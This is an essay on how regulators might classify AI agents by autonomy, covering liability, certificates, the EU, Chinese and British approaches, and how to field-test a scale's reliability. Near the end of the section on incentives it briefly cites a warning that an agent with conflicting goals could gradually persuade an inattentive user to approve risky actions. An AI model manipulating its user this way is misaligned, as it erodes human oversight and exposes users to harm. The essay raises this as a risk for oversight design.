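Legislators must decide what to classify before anyone can classify an AI agent. Some proposals assign a level to the whole agent. Chinese guidance from 2026 classifies the decisions an agent makes, while the EU AI Act classifies the purposes people use AI for. Four British regulators hold companies responsible however autonomous their agents are. Under each approach, assessors have different tasks and developers have different ways to reduce their obligations.

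### Liability by level

Soder and colleagues propose using autonomy levels to help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm, an approach that draws on British law for self-driving vehicles. Their five levels depend on the range of tasks an agent performs, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach.

Soder and colleagues base their argument on negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. People can take care only over things they control. If a user types one instruction and the agent spends an hour buying goods on the open web, the user has little chance to prevent a bad purchase, but the developer could have built in a spending limit. Soder and colleagues prefer autonomy to capability as a basis for liability because capability tests do not measure how much control users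 keep. They also prefer it to classifying agents by use, because a general-purpose agent has many uses with different risks.

An assessor would have to weigh the three criteria together, and they can point to different levels. The coding agent from the opening example does only one kind of work, which suggests a low level. But it decides how to do that work, and with permission it can change a company's live database, which suggests a higher level.

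Even if everyone agreed that an agent was at level 3, the proposal would not settle who is liable, because its summary and main text are inconsistent. In the summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text, users remain liable at levels 1 to 3 and liability moves away from them at levels 4 and 5.

Soder and colleagues suggest that strict liability, which applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution, might suit level 5 agents but probably not those at levels 1 to 3. At level 4, they think strict liability should depend on whether built-in checks, such as approval of plans or limits on which websites the agent can visit, reduce the risk enough. Two assessors could therefore agree that an agent is at level 4 but disagree about whether its checks are sufficient, and so about whether strict liability should apply.

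Disagreement between assessors would also matter less under the proposal because liability would shift gradually and never leave the user entirely. Suppose users bore 70% of a loss at level 3 and 50% at level 4. If two assessors differed by one level, a fifth of the loss would change hands, whereas a sharp threshold could move all of it. Weighted kappa would be a reasonable measure of agreement for a sliding scale like this, although it can hide disagreement at a threshold.

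The other is insurance on the British vehicle model, in which the insurer pays the victim first and recovers the money later. If an agent were assigned the wrong autonomy level, the wrong company would still end up paying, but the victim would not have to wait for experts to agree on the level.

Soder and colleagues acknowledge that giving assessors a way to measure their levels is a key challenge. A measure would have to cover an agent's tools, deployment and interactions with people as well as its skill.

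### Certificates by level

Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent's level before release, through the autonomy certificates described earlier. The developer would make an "autonomy case", with evidence that its agent behaves at a given level "and no higher". These cases are modelled on the safety cases that engineers write to argue that a system is safe in a given setting.

The best argument for certificates is that they separate what an agent can do from how much a person has to contribute. Many companies' safety policies combine the two by setting thresholds according to whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. Recording the person's contribution separately could direct testing to the parts of an agent that matter most, such as how a level 2 or 3 agent decides when to consult its user.

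Certificates would also have uses that tolerate more error than a legal duty does, because a wrong level might make a system inefficient but would not decide a lawsuit. Feng and colleagues would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Someone combining several agents could then avoid using only level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or only level 5 agents, which might hardly communicate.

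As a legal standard, "no higher" than a given autonomy level is demanding, because a certifier has to show that the agent does not exceed that level. If an agent that should always consult its user did so in all 300 independent test runs, the certifier could be 95% confident only that it fails to consult in less than about 1% of runs. If millions of people used the agent, it could still exceed its certified level many times a day.

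Repeated applications would make wrong certificates more likely. Under the proposal, a certifying body that is not satisfied asks the developer for a new version of the agent or of the autonomy case. If the body wrongly passed 10% of agents that belong one level higher, and its errors were independent, a developer that resubmitted such an agent with trivial changes would have a 41% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Feng and colleagues would allow for-profit companies to issue certificates, and a company that depends on developers' fees may find it hard to keep rejecting their agents. A regulator could limit attempts or require certifiers to publish refusals.

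### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People found the mistake by checking other warning systems, a check that would have been missing if an agent had full control over the response.

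On their scale, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond constraints people set in advance. Coding agents now write and run code in almost every session, so the classification depends on the constraints. The coding agent in the opening example needs permission before it changes a live database, but it chooses what code to write and when to run it. An assessor could treat the permission prompt as a meaningful constraint or as a minor exception to the agent's freedom.

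Feng and colleagues give two reasons why someone might still build an agent at their highest level of autonomy. Some information may be so complex that a user who intervened would add errors. An agent might also run in a sealed simulation where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. A ban on that level would prohibit some research that poses little danger unless it exempted such simulations, in which case assessors would have to judge how well the simulation is sealed as well as how autonomous the agent is.

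### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued a policy document on AI agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. An English translation by Geopolitechs, a website on technology policy, shows that the document does not rank agents by autonomy. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

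- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make alone.

Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the users have authorised.

Sorting by decision suits products that do many things. The same agent might reasonably compare train times on its own, buy a ticket with permission and never take out a loan. A single level for the whole product would have to average these activities or describe only the riskiest. Sorting by decision also stops a developer from making an unsupervised payment acceptable by requiring approval for a calendar entry.

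If assessors classified each kind of decision an agent makes instead of giving the agent an overall level of autonomy, they would have more to classify, but each mistake would matter less. Suppose an agent makes 20 kinds of decision and two assessors have a 95% chance of agreeing on each. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). On average, though, they would disagree about only one, and the rules for the other 19 would be unaffected. If they disagreed about an overall level, they could apply different rules to everything the agent does.

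The closest evidence on whether people agree about such decisions comes from *DelegationBench*, whose annotators often disagreed about what an agent should do. However, they had to judge each scenario for themselves. A regulator could decide many of these cases in advance by publishing a list of actions that require permission, such as payments above €50. Assessors would then only have to establish what the agent does.

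The Opinions contain no such list and leave the meaning of "authorisation" open. A user might approve one payment, all payments to one shop, or anything the agent considers useful. An assessor would also have to decide whether silence counts, as with the coding agent's comment box.

Under the document, how closely the state supervises an agent depends instead on where people use it and how much effect it could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies mainly on companies' own assessments, reporting, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation. In the American and OECD tests, people agreed more about a system's impact than about its autonomy, which is some reason to expect assessors to find this basis easier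 to apply. But a bank may use an office assistant to summarise loan applications, so the sector would have to be the customer's rather than the product's.

The governance provisions of the Opinions set no starting date and no penalties of their own, so they do not support a claim that the Opinions became binding on 15 July 2026. Most of these provisions set out what authorities and companies should develop. For example, the passage on decisions instructs them to define the boundaries but does not define any. The Opinions are therefore better evidence of how China intends to regulate agents than of how well assessors can apply its categories.

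### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The EU AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but for most systems, high-risk status depends on intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and also covers systems built into certain regulated products. As a result, a simple scoring program that helps decide who gets a job can be high-risk, while an agent that rewrites a company's billing software unsupervised may not be.

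Supporters of classifying systems by intended purpose can argue that purpose is more closely tied to harm than autonomy is. Someone who loses a job because of a biased score is no better off if a manager approved the decision. Developers also have to state the intended purpose in their documentation, so every assessor starts from the same description.

Companies have nevertheless found it hard to tell whether their systems are on the list. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, examined 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

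This study reported one classification for each system, so it did not measure agreement between assessors, but its results suggest how much they might disagree. If two assessors agreed on all the clear cases and tossed a coin for each unclear one, they would agree on 80% of systems, with a kappa of about 0.58. Real assessors would probably agree more often than chance on the unclear cases, but not on every clear one. In Constantinides and colleagues' study, raters often disagreed when they sorted uses by risk.

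The final Act added exceptions that may have made some systems harder to classify. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Another exception covers software that looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made, provided it is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". If a school uses software to check a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies, an assessor has to decide whether anyone properly reviews the results. Because that is a question about human control, classifying systems by use still requires judging their autonomy.

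Autonomy also affects what the Act requires after classification. Human oversight of a high-risk system has to be proportionate to its risks, its context and its "level of autonomy". The Commission can also consider a general-purpose model's autonomy when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. The Act provides no scale of autonomy for either decision. Misjudging autonomy when setting oversight would usually give a system the wrong safeguards, which is less serious than leaving it outside the law altogether.

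Soder and colleagues point out that general-purpose agents fit badly into the Act's list of high-risk uses. The coding agent, for example, could sort job applications if a customer asked it to. The Act deals with this partly by treating a business that repurposes a system for a high-risk use as the system's provider. The provider's duties then fall on the business that chose the use, which may know little about how the agent works.

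The EU AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not, and the Commission issued draft guidelines in 2026. Examples should help assessors classify systems that closely resemble them, although Schnitzer and colleagues' study did not settle whether examples improve agreement between assessors.

### Responsibility whatever the level

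The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026, the regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The statement explains how existing laws apply to these agents, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers to set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

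DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), a discussion paper that does not set policy, explains the regulators' reasoning more fully. Agents may act with some autonomy, but this "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds must still treat customers fairly, and a bank that uses an agent must still serve its customers well.

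The advantage of this approach is that a classification error cannot release a company from its responsibilities. A customer with a complaint does not have to prove how autonomous the agent was, and the developer gains nothing by arguing that it belonged at a lower level. The regulators can also act before researchers agree on a scale.

The discussion paper uses a five-level scale only to describe the technology. The levels, in order, are "tool", "assistant", "operator", "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". The paper cites Feng and colleagues for the idea of levels, but it uses "operator" and "collaborator" for AI systems at the third and fourth levels, whereas Feng and colleagues use them for users at the first and second.

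Products also rank very differently on the two scales. In March 2026 the DRCF considered its two highest levels mostly theoretical and placed most products at the second or third. Staufer and colleagues had already found products that could reach level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The DRCF's autonomous actor manages resources and improves itself, whereas Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent only has to work without its user. A duty that began at level 4 would have covered several popular products on Feng and colleagues' scale and almost none on the DRCF's. No duty depended on the DRCF's scale, so the difference did no harm.

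Firms that spoke to the DRCF called for rules that focus on outcomes and are tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Wiggin, a law firm, reports that businesses wanted regulators to consider what a system does as well as how autonomous it is, rather than simply separate agents from other software. Their request points to a weakness in the British approach, which makes a company responsible for everything its agent does but leaves it to guess how much supervision a regulator will consider sufficient.

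Other jurisdictions have also limited the legal effect of autonomy. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a conference abstract. Defendants can still argue about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, so a court may hear a good deal about the agent's autonomy. The abstract also describes the EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to take effect in December 2026, which makes producers strictly liable for defective software. A claimant would have to show that the software was defective, but would not have to establish its level of autonomy.

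### Judging whether human control is real

Even regulators that do not use levels sometimes have to judge human control. The DRCF's data protection member requires "meaningful human involvement" in some automated decisions, so someone has to check a company's claim that it has such involvement. The discussion paper also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval.

In September 2026, a parliamentary committee on human rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop was not enough, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wanted reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to form their own view of an automated decision. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

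These conditions are more specific than "meaningful". For the coding agent, an assessor could check whether the engineer sees the proposed database change, understands it, can refuse it and has time to do so. Assessors might agree from the software alone on whether the engineer sees the change and can refuse it. Whether the engineer understands the change and has time to refuse it depends on the engineer and the workplace, so two companies with the same agent could be assessed differently.

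Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. According to the conference abstract, the framework's idea of "meaningful human control" combines human understanding, the capacity to intervene and traceability. Traceability is probably the easiest to assess, because an assessor can check whether a log records an action. It is also the least informative about control, since even a perfect log can include actions that nobody could have stopped.

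### The incentive to declare a lower level

Under most of these approaches, a developer can reduce its obligations without making its agent safer.

| Basis of the rule | How to reduce obligations | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the whole agent | Add approval steps that users click through | How often users reject dangerous requests |
| Kind of decision | Split a large payment into small ones, or obtain broad permission at sign-up | Total payments and the wording of permissions |
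| Intended purpose | Describe the purpose narrowly and leave customers to go beyond it | What customers do with the product |
| Human involvement in a decision | Employ reviewers who have no time or power to disagree | Time spent on each case and the number of decisions changed |

Much of this evidence comes from products already in use, and developers hold most of it. An assessor who rates an agent before release would have to rely on tests or the developer's predictions.

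Some parties prefer a high level. Under Soder and colleagues' scheme, a user facing a claim for damages would want the court to place the agent at level 4 or 5, while the agent's developer would argue for level 3 or below. Each could hire an expert, whose rating might favour the side that paid, as forensic psychologists' assessments tended to do. Developers may also advertise a high level of autonomy to customers while declaring a low one to regulators, as Tesla did with its cars.

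Soder and colleagues regard the incentive to reach a lower autonomy level as an advantage because it could encourage developers to add controls. If the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, developers might build level 3 or 4 agents instead, with features such as user approval for financial transactions. They would have less reason to invest in such controls if the law treated every level alike.

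That reply works only if assessors can tell effective controls from superficial ones. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a clearly dangerous command, so an approval step can provide very little protection. The calculation below shows how much depends on the assessors' accuracy.

Suppose the duties at level 4 cost a developer €500,000 a year. The developer could claim level 3 by adding a confirmation box that users ignore, which would cost €20,000, or controls that users actually use, which would cost €300,000, including lost sales to customers who dislike interruptions. If assessors judge the change ineffective, the agent stays at level 4 and the developer pays for the duties as well.

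| Developer's choice | Average cost if assessors are right 90% of the time | Average cost if they are right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept level 4 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Add a confirmation box | €470,000 | €395,000 |
| Build effective controls | €350,000 | €425,000 |

Effective controls are the cheapest option with the more accurate assessors, as Soder and colleagues would hope. The confirmation box is cheaper with the less accurate ones, because they often pass it and often fail good controls. The two options cost the same when assessors are right 78% of the time.

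Fines could only partly compensate for weak assessment. With assessors who are right 75% of the time, a €100,000 fine for failing the assessment would make effective controls the cheapest choice again. A €400,000 fine would fall on so many developers with good controls that accepting level 4 would cost less than trying to leave it. The figures are invented, and real assessors would probably make one kind of error more often than the other. But the example shows that unreliable classification weakens the incentive for safer design that levels are supposed to create.

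As another deterrent, China's Opinions encourage industry bodies to set up voluntary credit ratings for companies in the agent market and to penalise false advertising and the concealment of defects. A developer that understated its agent's autonomy could then lose business as well as its classification if it were caught.

A user's effective control over an agent can also weaken after an honest assessment. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The certificates they propose would need renewal only when the agent or its setting changes, so an agent would keep its certificate even if its user stopped reading its requests for approval.

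## How to run a field trial of an autonomy classification

The World Health Organization tested the ICD-11 while it was still a draft. The field studies involved 19,000 health professionals from 165 countries, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. Some studies used written cases and others used real patients. Before any legal duty depended on an autonomy scale, a regulator could test it on both written cases and real agents and rewrite whatever failed.

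### Written cases that differ in one feature

Claudino, Pike and colleagues (2019), in *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, asked 2,288 clinicians to diagnose two written cases each. They randomly assigned each clinician to the ICD-10 or the draft ICD-11 rules, and to one of eight comparisons that tested particular changes to the rules. A similar study of obsessive-compulsive disorders, *Accuracy of diagnostic judgments using ICD-11 vs ICD-10*, used nine pairs of cases and 1,717 clinicians.

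One of the eight comparisons tested a new rule that patients with anorexia keep the diagnosis until their recovery has lasted a year. The two cases described patients who had regained a healthy weight, one less than a year ago and the other more than a year ago. Under the draft rules, 84.6% of clinicians correctly kept the diagnosis for the recent recovery. Only 38.4% correctly dropped it for the longer one, and 53.1% kept it. Two clinicians would agree at least 72% of the time about the recent recovery, but about 43% of the time about the longer one.

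Because the two cases were otherwise so similar, the researchers knew which rule had caused the trouble. They then took the clinicians through the definition item by item. Of the 69 who had wrongly kept the diagnosis, 62 recognised that the recovery had lasted at least a year, yet only 15 changed their answer. According to the paper's discussion, virtually all of them changed it, but the results do not support this. Most of these clinicians knew the relevant fact but did not draw the conclusion the rule required, so a checklist of facts may not be enough to make assessors agree. The final guidelines contain a fuller definition of recovery.

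Pairs of cases can also show whether irrelevant details influence assessors. Body weight is not a criterion for binge eating disorder, but clinicians using the draft rules recognised the disorder more often in an obese patient (90.5%) than in a slightly overweight one (82.4%).

A regulator could write two descriptions of the coding agent from the opening example. In one, the agent waits until the user responds to its plan, and in the other it starts work after 60 seconds without a response. If assessors gave both versions the same level under a scale meant to separate them, the scale would need clearer wording about what counts when the user doesn't respond. Another pair could differ only in whether the developer advertises the agent as "autonomous", which should not affect the level assessors assign.

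*Vignette methodologies for studying clinicians' decision-making* (Evans, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test many features at once. Software assembles each case from randomly chosen details, and researchers estimate how much each detail changes participants' answers. The paper's example allows 6,912 versions of a single patient. In a case about an AI agent, the details could include how long it waits for a reply, how much it can spend and whether anyone can undo its actions.

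Evans and colleagues also discuss the main criticism of written cases, that people may respond differently to a text than to a real situation. The difference could be large for AI agents, because a written case gives assessors facts that they would otherwise have to find in settings and logs. Written cases can therefore show whether the rules are clear, but testing whether assessors find the right facts requires a trial on real agents.

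### Two clinicians at one interview

The largest ICD-11 study with real patients took place at 28 centres in 13 countries. Reed, Sharan and colleagues, in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (2018), had 339 clinicians, working in pairs, assess 1,806 patients. One clinician interviewed the patient while the other observed and could ask further questions at the end. Each then independently recorded up to three diagnoses. The clinicians had received about two hours of training in the new rules for each of the two groups of disorders studied.

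Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. It was 0.87 for schizophrenia and 0.64 for a single episode of depression. These figures are much higher than those from the DSM-5 trials, but Reed and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets. The DSM-5 trials used separate interviews, which usually produce lower agreement because the clinicians may get different information.

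*The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM-5 and ICD-11* compares the two methods using one scripted interview and people trained to play patients. For two ICD-11 diagnoses, kappa was 0.80 and 0.79 when two clinicians held separate interviews, and 0.96 and 1.00 when clinicians judged a recording of the same interview. For a pain disorder, kappa was higher for separate interviews (1.00) than for recordings (0.77). The study had only 32 pairs of interviews, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

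Reed and colleagues chose the shared interview to find faults in the rules. The equivalent for AI agents is to have two assessors watch the same test run. Since both see the same behaviour, any disagreement probably comes from the scale or how they apply it. Under a law, however, each certifier would run its own tests, and two certifiers might never see the same behaviour. Publishing only the agreement from shared runs would overstate how consistent certifiers would be, so the trial also needs separate assessments.

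### Choosing the agents

The regulator first has to specify what the assessors are rating. Each entry in the trial should be a named version of a product with a stated permission mode, set of tools and environment. The developer should supply a copy that won't change during the trial.

A trial can include several configurations of one product, but they provide less information than the same number of separate products, because an assessor who misreads one configuration will probably misread the others. Suppose the trial includes 82 products in three configurations each, for 246 entries. If the correlation between results for the same product is 0.3, the trial is about as informative as one with 154 separate products (246 / (1 + 2 × 0.3)).

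Many of the agents in the trial should be near the legal threshold, because a random sample of the market might contain mostly easy cases and reveal little about the difficult ones. Reed and colleagues recruited patients with relevant symptoms without settling their diagnoses in advance. Two people who take no further part in the trial could quickly sort the agents into "clearly below", "near the line" and "clearly above". Half of the sample could then come from the middle group and a quarter from each of the others. The assessors should not see how the agents were sorted.

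If half the agents in a trial are borderline, assessors will agree less often than they would across the market, where fewer agents are borderline. Suppose assessors agree on 65% of borderline agents and 95% of the others. They would agree on 80% of agents in the trial, but on 92% in a market where only a tenth of agents are borderline. A regulator should publish the figures for both groups, because a developer with a borderline product needs to know how often assessors agree on products like it.

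### Choosing the assessors and what they see

The assessors should include developers, auditors and regulatory staff, since all three may have to apply the scale. Nobody should rate an agent they helped to build or select. Reed and colleagues similarly barred clinicians from interviewing patients they had referred. They acknowledge that their volunteer clinicians probably had a special interest in diagnosis and worked at leading hospitals, which would have raised agreement. An autonomy trial that recruited only researchers who write about autonomy scales would have the same weakness.

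Pairs of assessors should change throughout the trial. In *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, researchers rotated clinicians through 21 pairings because partners who always work together may develop shared habits that raise their agreement.

The trial should also vary the evidence each assessor gets. All of them would receive the manual, the advertising and the developer's declared settings, and some would also get the source code, logs of past use or a live test. The live test should include runs in which nobody answers the agent's requests for approval. Different people should rate the same agent with different evidence, because an assessor who has seen the code can't then rate the agent without that knowledge.

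Clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times report that past records improve diagnosis because they make up for what patients forget or misreport. Logs might similarly make up for a manual that describes an agent's controls inaccurately.

Assessors should submit their ratings before discussing them, along with an answer for every criterion and a short reason for the final level. Claudino and colleagues also asked clinicians who chose an unexpected diagnosis to explain it, without telling them it was considered wrong. The explanations helped the researchers find confusing passages.

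The final step is to repeat the assessment after an update. New assessors can rate both the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old version. Any change in the frozen copy's results would have to come from the assessors or their tests, and any further change in the updated version's results would come from the update. Psychiatrists can't separate the two this way because they can reassess only the patient as they are now. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, a second interviewer who did not know the earlier result saw each person nine days later on average. In a pooled analysis of 46 studies of scripted psychiatric interviews, covered in HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses*, kappa between repeated interviews was 0.69. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the patients.

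### Where the disagreement comes from

With these ratings, a regulator can separate the causes of disagreement by comparing different pairs of ratings. Suppose assessors place half the agents above the legal threshold, and the trial produces these invented results:

| Ratings compared | Pairs on opposite sides of the line | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same evidence, same version | 20% | 0.60 |
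| Same agent, before and after an update | 25% | 0.50 |
| Same agent, different evidence | 30% | 0.40 |
| Two different agents | 50% | 0 |

Each pair of ratings comes from two different assessors. Their baseline disagreement rate is 20%. Different evidence adds 10 percentage points, and an update adds five. If these effects add up, two assessors with different evidence and different versions would disagree 35% of the time.

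Part of the basic 20% arises because some assessors are stricter than others. The regulator can measure this by assigning agents to assessors at random and comparing the share that each assessor places above the line. If those shares typically differ from the average by 14 percentage points, after allowing for chance, strictness accounts for about four of the 20 points (2 × 0.14²). The other 16 points come from equally strict assessors interpreting the same agent differently.

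This is a simple variance breakdown. If a rating counts as 1 above the line and 0 below it, the variance of the ratings is half the share of pairs that differ. The 50 points of difference between random pairs of ratings therefore divide as follows:

| Source | Points out of 50 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between agents | 15 | None needed |
| Ambiguous agents | 16 | Better criteria |
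| Strict and lenient assessors | 4 | Training |
| Different evidence | 10 | Disclosure duties |
| Updates | 5 | A shorter-lived label |

In this example, even perfect training in how strictly to apply the scale would remove only four of the 35 points of disagreement, while requiring that every assessor get the same evidence could remove 10. A regulator that saw only the overall kappa of 0.30 might have spent its budget on training.

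Reed and colleagues similarly recommend changing a rule if many clinicians cannot match real patients to it, but they think training is a better way to address individual errors. The reasons assessors record would help a regulator choose between changing the criteria and training the assessors. For instance, if most disputed agents had a comment box, the criteria would need a rule about how to treat silence.

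When an agent's rating changes after an update, both ratings could be right, each for its own version. Better criteria would not prevent these rating changes, but the label could expire whenever an update changes the agent's permissions or default settings.

In practice, the causes of disagreement will overlap somewhat. If lenient assessors rely more on the developer's manual, for example, training and disclosure would address some of the same disagreements.

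### How many agents the trial needs

The standard error of kappa measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. For two assessors and *n* agents it is roughly:

standard error = √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Po is observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common classes, Pe is 0.5. If kappa is about 0.6, Po is about 0.8 and the standard error is about 0.8/√n. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

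| Agents | 95% margin around a kappa of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.50 |
| 60 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | ±0.16 |
| 246 | ±0.10 |
| 984 | ±0.05 |

A trial with ten agents could hardly distinguish poor agreement between assessors from perfect agreement. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many agents. More assessors per agent would also help, but they could not replace a larger sample, because a hundred assessors could establish almost exactly how often people agree about those ten agents and still learn little about the rest of the market.

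*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* provides real data for checking the formula. The two interviews gave the same result on major depression for 54 of 60 people, and chance agreement was about 0.56, which gives a kappa of 0.77. The formula gives a range of 0.60 to 0.95 around that kappa, which matches the published range.

The number of agents in the rarer class matters as much as the total, which is another reason to choose the sample deliberately. In Reed and colleagues' study, the 95% range for kappa was 0.84 to 0.89 for schizophrenia, which clinicians diagnosed 725 times, and 0.51 to 0.84 for delusional disorder, which they diagnosed 30 times. *The Italian ICD-11 field trial* reports a range of 0.59 to 0.93 for schizoaffective disorder, based on 20 diagnoses at the Italian centre alone. If only 12% of the agents in an autonomy trial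 were above the line, a margin of 0.1 would require roughly 670 agents instead of 246.

A regulator could use all 246 agents to test the kind of evidence that certifiers would normally have, such as documents and a live test, and 60 of them would be enough for the other parts of the trial. With two assessors per agent, the first part would take 492 ratings. Testing the three other kinds of evidence on the 60 agents would add 360, and rating their old and new versions after an update would add 240. The total is 1,092 ratings, or 28 for each of 39 assessors.

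Each of the 60 agents would have eight ratings before the update, two for each kind of evidence. That gives 24 pairs of ratings per agent in which the raters saw different evidence, so the trial could measure the effect of evidence more precisely than the ±0.20 in the table. The trial could still miss an effect as small as the five points attributed to updates in the example.

### Revising the scale between rounds

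A regulator can use early rounds to improve the scale, for example by merging adjacent levels, but only if the law treats them alike. If a duty begins at level 4, merging levels 4 and 5 loses no legally important distinction. The merger would raise overall agreement but not necessarily agreement about the duty, since two assessors who chose levels 4 and 5 already agreed that the duty applied.

Another option is to replace adjectives with yes-or-no questions. Cihon and colleagues did this using settings in the code. An assessor could check whether the developer had set a maximum number of rounds for interactions between an application's sub-agents, instead of deciding whether those interactions were "bounded". A precise question helps only if its answer settles the original judgment, and the setting for an agent's actions did not.

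Reed and colleagues question how much precision helps. The ICD-11 mostly avoids strict cut-offs and symptom counts, and they argue that their results challenge the assumption that flexible rules are less reliable. They suggest that training in diagnosis and interviewing might achieve more than refining the criteria further. Their evidence is limited because the shared interviews raised agreement and no group used stricter rules on the same patients. In the anorexia case, however, clinicians struggled with a rule that did have a definite time limit.

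The best way to choose between two wordings is to test both on the same cases. In *Interrater reliability of the DSM-5 and ICD-11 Criterion A for PTSD*, ten raters applied two definitions of a traumatic event to 200 descriptions written by parents. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.105 higher with the ICD-11 definition. Kappa was 0.103 lower for descriptions that involved death, serious injury or a threat to life, although the researchers had expected it to be higher. Experts who revise an autonomy scale may also misjudge which cases raters will agree on.

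Rating each attribute separately would help locate the source of disagreement between assessors. If they agreed about when an agent asks for approval but disagreed about what it can do without asking, the regulator could keep the first question and rewrite the second.

The regulator must test each revised scale on new agents, because a rule written to resolve the last round's disputes will work well on the agents that caused them. Assessors may also remember the earlier cases or have heard about them. Boberg and colleagues wrote seven new cases for their survey partly because doctors might already know the published ones. A regulator could revise the scale on groups of about 60 agents and keep the main sample of 246 unseen until the final round.

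Retesting matters because revisions can fail. An early ICD-11 study found that clinicians inconsistently applied a new rule for post-traumatic stress disorder, which required patients to re-experience the event as if it were happening now, not just remember it. The World Health Organization clarified the wording before Reed and colleagues' study, but kappa for the disorder was still only 0.49. The organization also revised the rules for panic disorder and a type of short-lived psychosis after that study, so the study's kappas for those two disorders were measured with wording that predates the final manual.

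### Assessors with a stake in the result

Assessors hired by developers could agree closely and still rate every agent too low, so the trial should compare ratings from assessors with different interests.

A regulator could randomly assign assessors to work for a developer, for the regulator or for a customer claiming damages. All three groups would receive the same evidence about the same agents. The developer's assessors would know that their client wanted a low autonomy level and might hire them again. If they placed fewer agents above the regulatory threshold than the regulator's assessors did, their role would be the likely cause, because the assignment was random.

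This test needs fewer agents than the main trial. It compares the share of agents that each side places above the line. If the two sides disagree on about 20% of agents, 77 agents are enough to measure the difference between those shares to within about 10 percentage points. One assessor from each side would rate each agent, which takes 154 ratings. Adding an assessor from the customer's side would take another 77.

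The trial should also test whether developers can lower an agent's level without giving its user any more control. The regulator could pay engineers to try this, perhaps by adding approval boxes or rewriting the manual. Other assessors would then rate the original and altered versions without knowing which was which. If many altered agents dropped below the regulatory threshold, the criteria would need to change, even if assessors agreed on every rating.

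### A pass mark set in advance

The regulator should publish its pass mark before anyone sees the results. In psychiatry, the standard changed between trials. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2018), a letter by researchers who ran the DSM-III trials, points out that their results would have been a "cause for celebration" by the standard proposed for DSM-5.

A pass mark also has to allow for sampling error. The DSM-5 researchers decided in advance to aim for a standard error below 0.1, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. With equally common classes and a kappa of 0.6, meeting that target takes more than 64 agents. A stricter rule would pass a scale only if the whole 95% confidence interval for kappa is above the mark. If the pass mark for a ban were 0.80, a scale with an observed kappa of 0.90 would pass with about 73 agents, while one with a kappa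 of 0.85 would need about 427.

The pass mark should specify the legal threshold, the statistic, the evidence assessors receive and the mix of agents in the sample. Otherwise, an agency disappointed by a kappa of 0.55 could report a weighted kappa for all five levels instead. There should be separate pass marks for agents near the legal threshold and for the difference between paid and neutral assessors. If the scale fails, the regulator should either revise and retest it or base the duty on something else.

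### Cost, secret code and fast-changing products

The main trial and the two-sided test of paid assessors would require 1,246 ratings. If each took a day and cost €800, the total would be about €1 million, before any early rounds or payments to developers. In the earlier example, needless testing cost €50,000 per agent, so preventing 20 unnecessary tests would recover that €1 million. If a law affected only a handful of products, examining each one might be cheaper than running a trial.

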